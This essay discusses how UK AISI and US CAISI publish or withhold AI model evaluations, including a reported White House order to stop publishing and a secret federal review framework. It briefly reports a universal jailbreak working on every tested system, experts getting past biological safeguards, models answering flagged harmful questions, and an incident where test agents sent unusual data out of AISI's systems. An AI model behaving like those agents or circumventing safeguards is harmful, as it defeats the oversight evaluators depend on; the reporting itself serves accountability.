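CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 is close to a full report. Its 21 pages include scores, margins of error, model settings and a description of every benchmark. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, uses a shorter format that gives the main findings and an outline of the tests. The table compares these two formats with three less open ones.

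| Format | Example | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | CAISI on GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Most capability scores, by repeating the public tests |
| Key findings with methods | AISI on Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Whether the tests support the conclusions, but few of the scores |
| Totals across unnamed models | AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, December 2025 | The general trend |
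| Private report to the developer | CAISI's findings on ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | Only what the developer later publishes |
| Classified report | The federal review of OpenAI's Astra | Nothing |

The last example is partly an inference. OpenAI submitted Astra to the review, which uses a classified benchmark, but nobody has publicly confirmed that a written assessment exists.

### How AISI came to name models

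The AI Security Institute (AISI) began testing models in November 2023, and for two years it shared most of its results only with the rest of government and the developers. But in May 2024 it published a snapshot of its methods and results on hacking, chemistry, biology, agents and safeguards, and late that year it published its joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 was much broader, covering more than 30 systems. The UK government called it AISI's first public analysis of trends. AISI did not name the systems behind its own results, saying it wanted to show general progress rather than compare models or developers.

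AISI still disclosed a good deal, though it kept the details of its most hazardous tasks secret. Its chemistry and biology tests had over 280 questions each, and it gave human experts' scores for comparison. It repeated most tasks ten times per model. It reported that the best models could complete half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from under 9% in late 2023. It also reported finding a universal jailbreak, which works for many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested.

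The main drawback of keeping systems anonymous is clearest in AISI's results on safeguards against biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to get round the safeguards of one leading system, but over seven hours for another released six months later. AISI presented this as progress, but readers cannot tell whether the same company made both systems. If it did, its safeguards improved greatly in half a year. If not, one company may have put in more effort than the other, which AISI considers the main reason safeguards differ.

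Anonymity also prevents customers from finding out whether their chatbot is the one that took ten minutes to break. Outsiders cannot compare AISI's result with the developer's system card or ask the developer whether it has fixed the problem.

Some results are also hard to interpret because AISI's main text does not give the underlying rates. AISI found that people without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus when they used leading models instead of the internet alone. That could mean a rise in the success rate from 10% to 34%, or from 50% to 82%. The difference would matter a great deal to anyone judging the danger.

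The report also became outdated quickly. AISI had estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, AISI shortened this estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. This time AISI named the models, so readers could see that models from two companies had exceeded it.

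AISI published several more results on named models in 2026, including its unfavourable findings on GPT-6 Astra. It also published a summary and a full technical report on a failure of its own. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a hacking evaluation. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the agents in the test had access to the open internet and that some safety filters were off.

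### The order to stop publishing

CAISI was publishing results on named models before AISI released its trends report. It released its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025 and its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. Four days later it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Chris Fall, CAISI's director at the time, said the agreements would help it expand its work "in the public interest" (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

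The White House had CAISI take the announcement down soon afterwards, while officials finished the executive order of 2 June. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) noted that the order gave CAISI no role.

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. The article, which appears in full in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relied on unnamed sources. The White House neither confirmed nor denied the instruction in its statement.

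The Journal's sources did not mention any secret that CAISI had revealed. Some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, was urging the administration to preserve the centre's powers.

On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser. He supported the NSA's involvement but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek helps businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

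Three weeks later, on 17 July, NIST published CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 followed on 23 July. The administration does not seem to have explained why it allowed either assessment to be published, so it is unclear whether Budd's letter made any difference.

### What the limit covered

The reported instruction applied to public assessments of models, and CAISI kept testing them and working with other agencies. The limit was supposed to last while agencies carried out the order, but the GLM-5.2 assessment came out two weeks before the agencies' deadline for the review framework. Either officials had already relaxed the limit or they made an exception.

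CAISSI has continued to publish guidance on methods. In November NIST asked for comments on the centre's draft about uplift studies, two weeks after the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". That claim is too broad if it includes guidance, but it may well be right about assessments of models. The latest such assessment seems to be NIST's estimate of GLM-5.3's hacking ability, which The Straits Times reported in September.

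CAISI was already treating American and Chinese models differently before June. Every model assessment it has published under the name CAISI seems to have evaluated a Chinese model, with American models included for comparison. Its GLM-5.2 assessment names Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and gives their scores. But the text of the Kimi K3 assessment, by UK AISI and CAISI, gives only averages for the most capable American models.

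The limit therefore did not stop CAISI from publishing scores for named American models. But when CAISI found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI published the account of them. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 and has published only a handful.

There may be an innocent explanation. CAISI can test a Chinese open-weight model without an agreement, but its original agreements with American developers did not provide for telling the public about the tests. Still, Americans who want to read a government's criticism of an American model mostly have to rely on the British government.

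### The unpublished framework

The federal review of models before release is more secret than CAISI's work. The June order classifies the review's benchmark and threshold. The framework is unclassified, but the White House has still withheld it. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Officials went through the framework with companies on 4 August. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, they had not seen the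 details of the final version before the meeting. Companies that were not invited might have to decide whether to take part without seeing the framework.

Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Missing it does those developers little harm for now, because the framework excludes open-weight models. The secrecy is a bigger problem for a small company with a capable closed model.

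The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News (2026) reported that the government also had no duty to publish its review results or name the participants. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October, and it seems not to have been released by the start of December. Conner asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer would show whether the White House's September request to withhold models from AISI was a one-off or part of the review's normal terms.

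### The case for secrecy

The strongest reason for secrecy is that some details are dangerous in themselves. If AISI published a working jailbreak together with its questions about viruses, that would save attackers a lot of effort.

Publishing a test can also ruin it. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which developed the DualChem chemistry benchmark with CAISSI, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones. But Scale could keep the questions private and still publish its findings. One surprising finding was that models often identified a question as having possible harmful uses but answered it anyway.

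Companies also have commercial reasons to keep evaluation results secret. A report on an unreleased model could reveal its abilities to competitors or force its developer to announce it early. These reasons are much weaker after release, when competitors can buy access and run their own tests.

The hardest argument to assess is that companies will share less with a tester that publishes. The risk is real because companies cooperate voluntarily, but the evidence from OpenAI is encouraging. AISI published its unfavourable account of GPT-6 Astra in September, and by December it had tested GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards disabled, which is difficult without the developer's help. Anthropic did withhold Mythos 5.1 from AISI, but White House pressure is a more likely explanation than anything AISI had published.

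### The case for publication

Other researchers can find mistakes in a published result. They can also compare it with the developer's claims, as they could with AISI's account of Astra. Only the officials who read a secret assessment can question it, though it may be just as accurate.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not accept AI outputs on "institutional faith" in place of verifiable evidence. The same standard should apply to government tests of AI. Because CAISI has a duty to promote American technology, it has more need than most evaluators to let others check its work.

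Published results are also useful to people who cannot run the tests themselves. Federal agencies can get CAISI's help through NIST's agreement with the General Services Administration, but a small hospital or a start-up choosing a model cannot. Smaller developers also learn from published methods. If only the largest companies see how the government tests models, smaller ones cannot prepare for the tests.

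### What governments should withhold

Governments have good reason to keep individual test questions, their answers and working attacks secret. But testers can nearly always publish the rest of the method without helping an attacker, including the number of tasks, the subjects they cover, the model version, the computing budget and the scoring rule. AISI described much of this for its biology tests without revealing the hazardous tasks.

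Testers should usually publish their results after a delay rather than keep them secret permanently. When a tester finds a flaw in a closed model, the developer should have time to repair it before criminals hear about it, and then the public should learn what the tester found. For an open-weight model, a prompt warning probably helps defenders more than a delay would, since attackers can discover the model's abilities themselves.

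If a government cannot publish a test's result, it can still disclose that it ran the test. A dated list of completed evaluations would show whether it publishes only the convenient results. It could list tests of unreleased models after those models launch.

Secrecy is hardest to justify for the rules of a review. Even if the exact threshold for review has to stay secret, governments have no good reason to hide how long a review lasts, who may see the model, how a company can object or what happens when time runs out. Companies need to know these rules before they volunteer, and publishing them would not help an attacker.

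### Questions to ask about a published result

The GLM-5.2 assessment is a good report to practise on, because CAISI disclosed more than usual.

1. **What exactly did the testers run?** CAISI used a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seems to serve the same version to its own users. It reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that the compression had not significantly harmed the model.

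2. **Which results can others repeat?** Eight of the nine capability benchmarks are public. CAISI's tests of agent hijacking, malicious hacking requests and sensitive biology questions are private. Outsiders can therefore check most of what CAISI found about the model's abilities but much less of what it found about safeguards. They also cannot easily repeat the scores for American models, which CAISI tested with their filters off.

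3. **What is missing, and is there a good reason?** CAISI stated how many malicious hacking requests it used, but its description of the biology test does not include the number of questions. Withholding the questions is sensible. Withholding the number only makes the result harder to judge.

4. **Does the result agree with the developer's claims?** Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. CAISI disagreed, citing its private benchmark, PortBench. Readers do not have to rely on that test alone, because GLM-5.2 also scored 12 points below Opus 4.8 on the public SWE-Bench Verified. CAISI acknowledged that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators'.

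5. **Has the report changed since the tests ended?** The cover is dated 8 July, but the text includes Z.ai's market value on 17 July, the day of publication. Someone therefore edited the report after the date on its cover. This edit is harmless, but a list of changes would show whether there were others.

6. **Who decided to publish it, and what else did they have?** CAISI released the assessment after officials had reportedly told it to stop, and the findings put American models ahead. This is no reason to doubt the scores, most of which others can check. It is a reason to ask what CAISI found in the evaluations it has not published.
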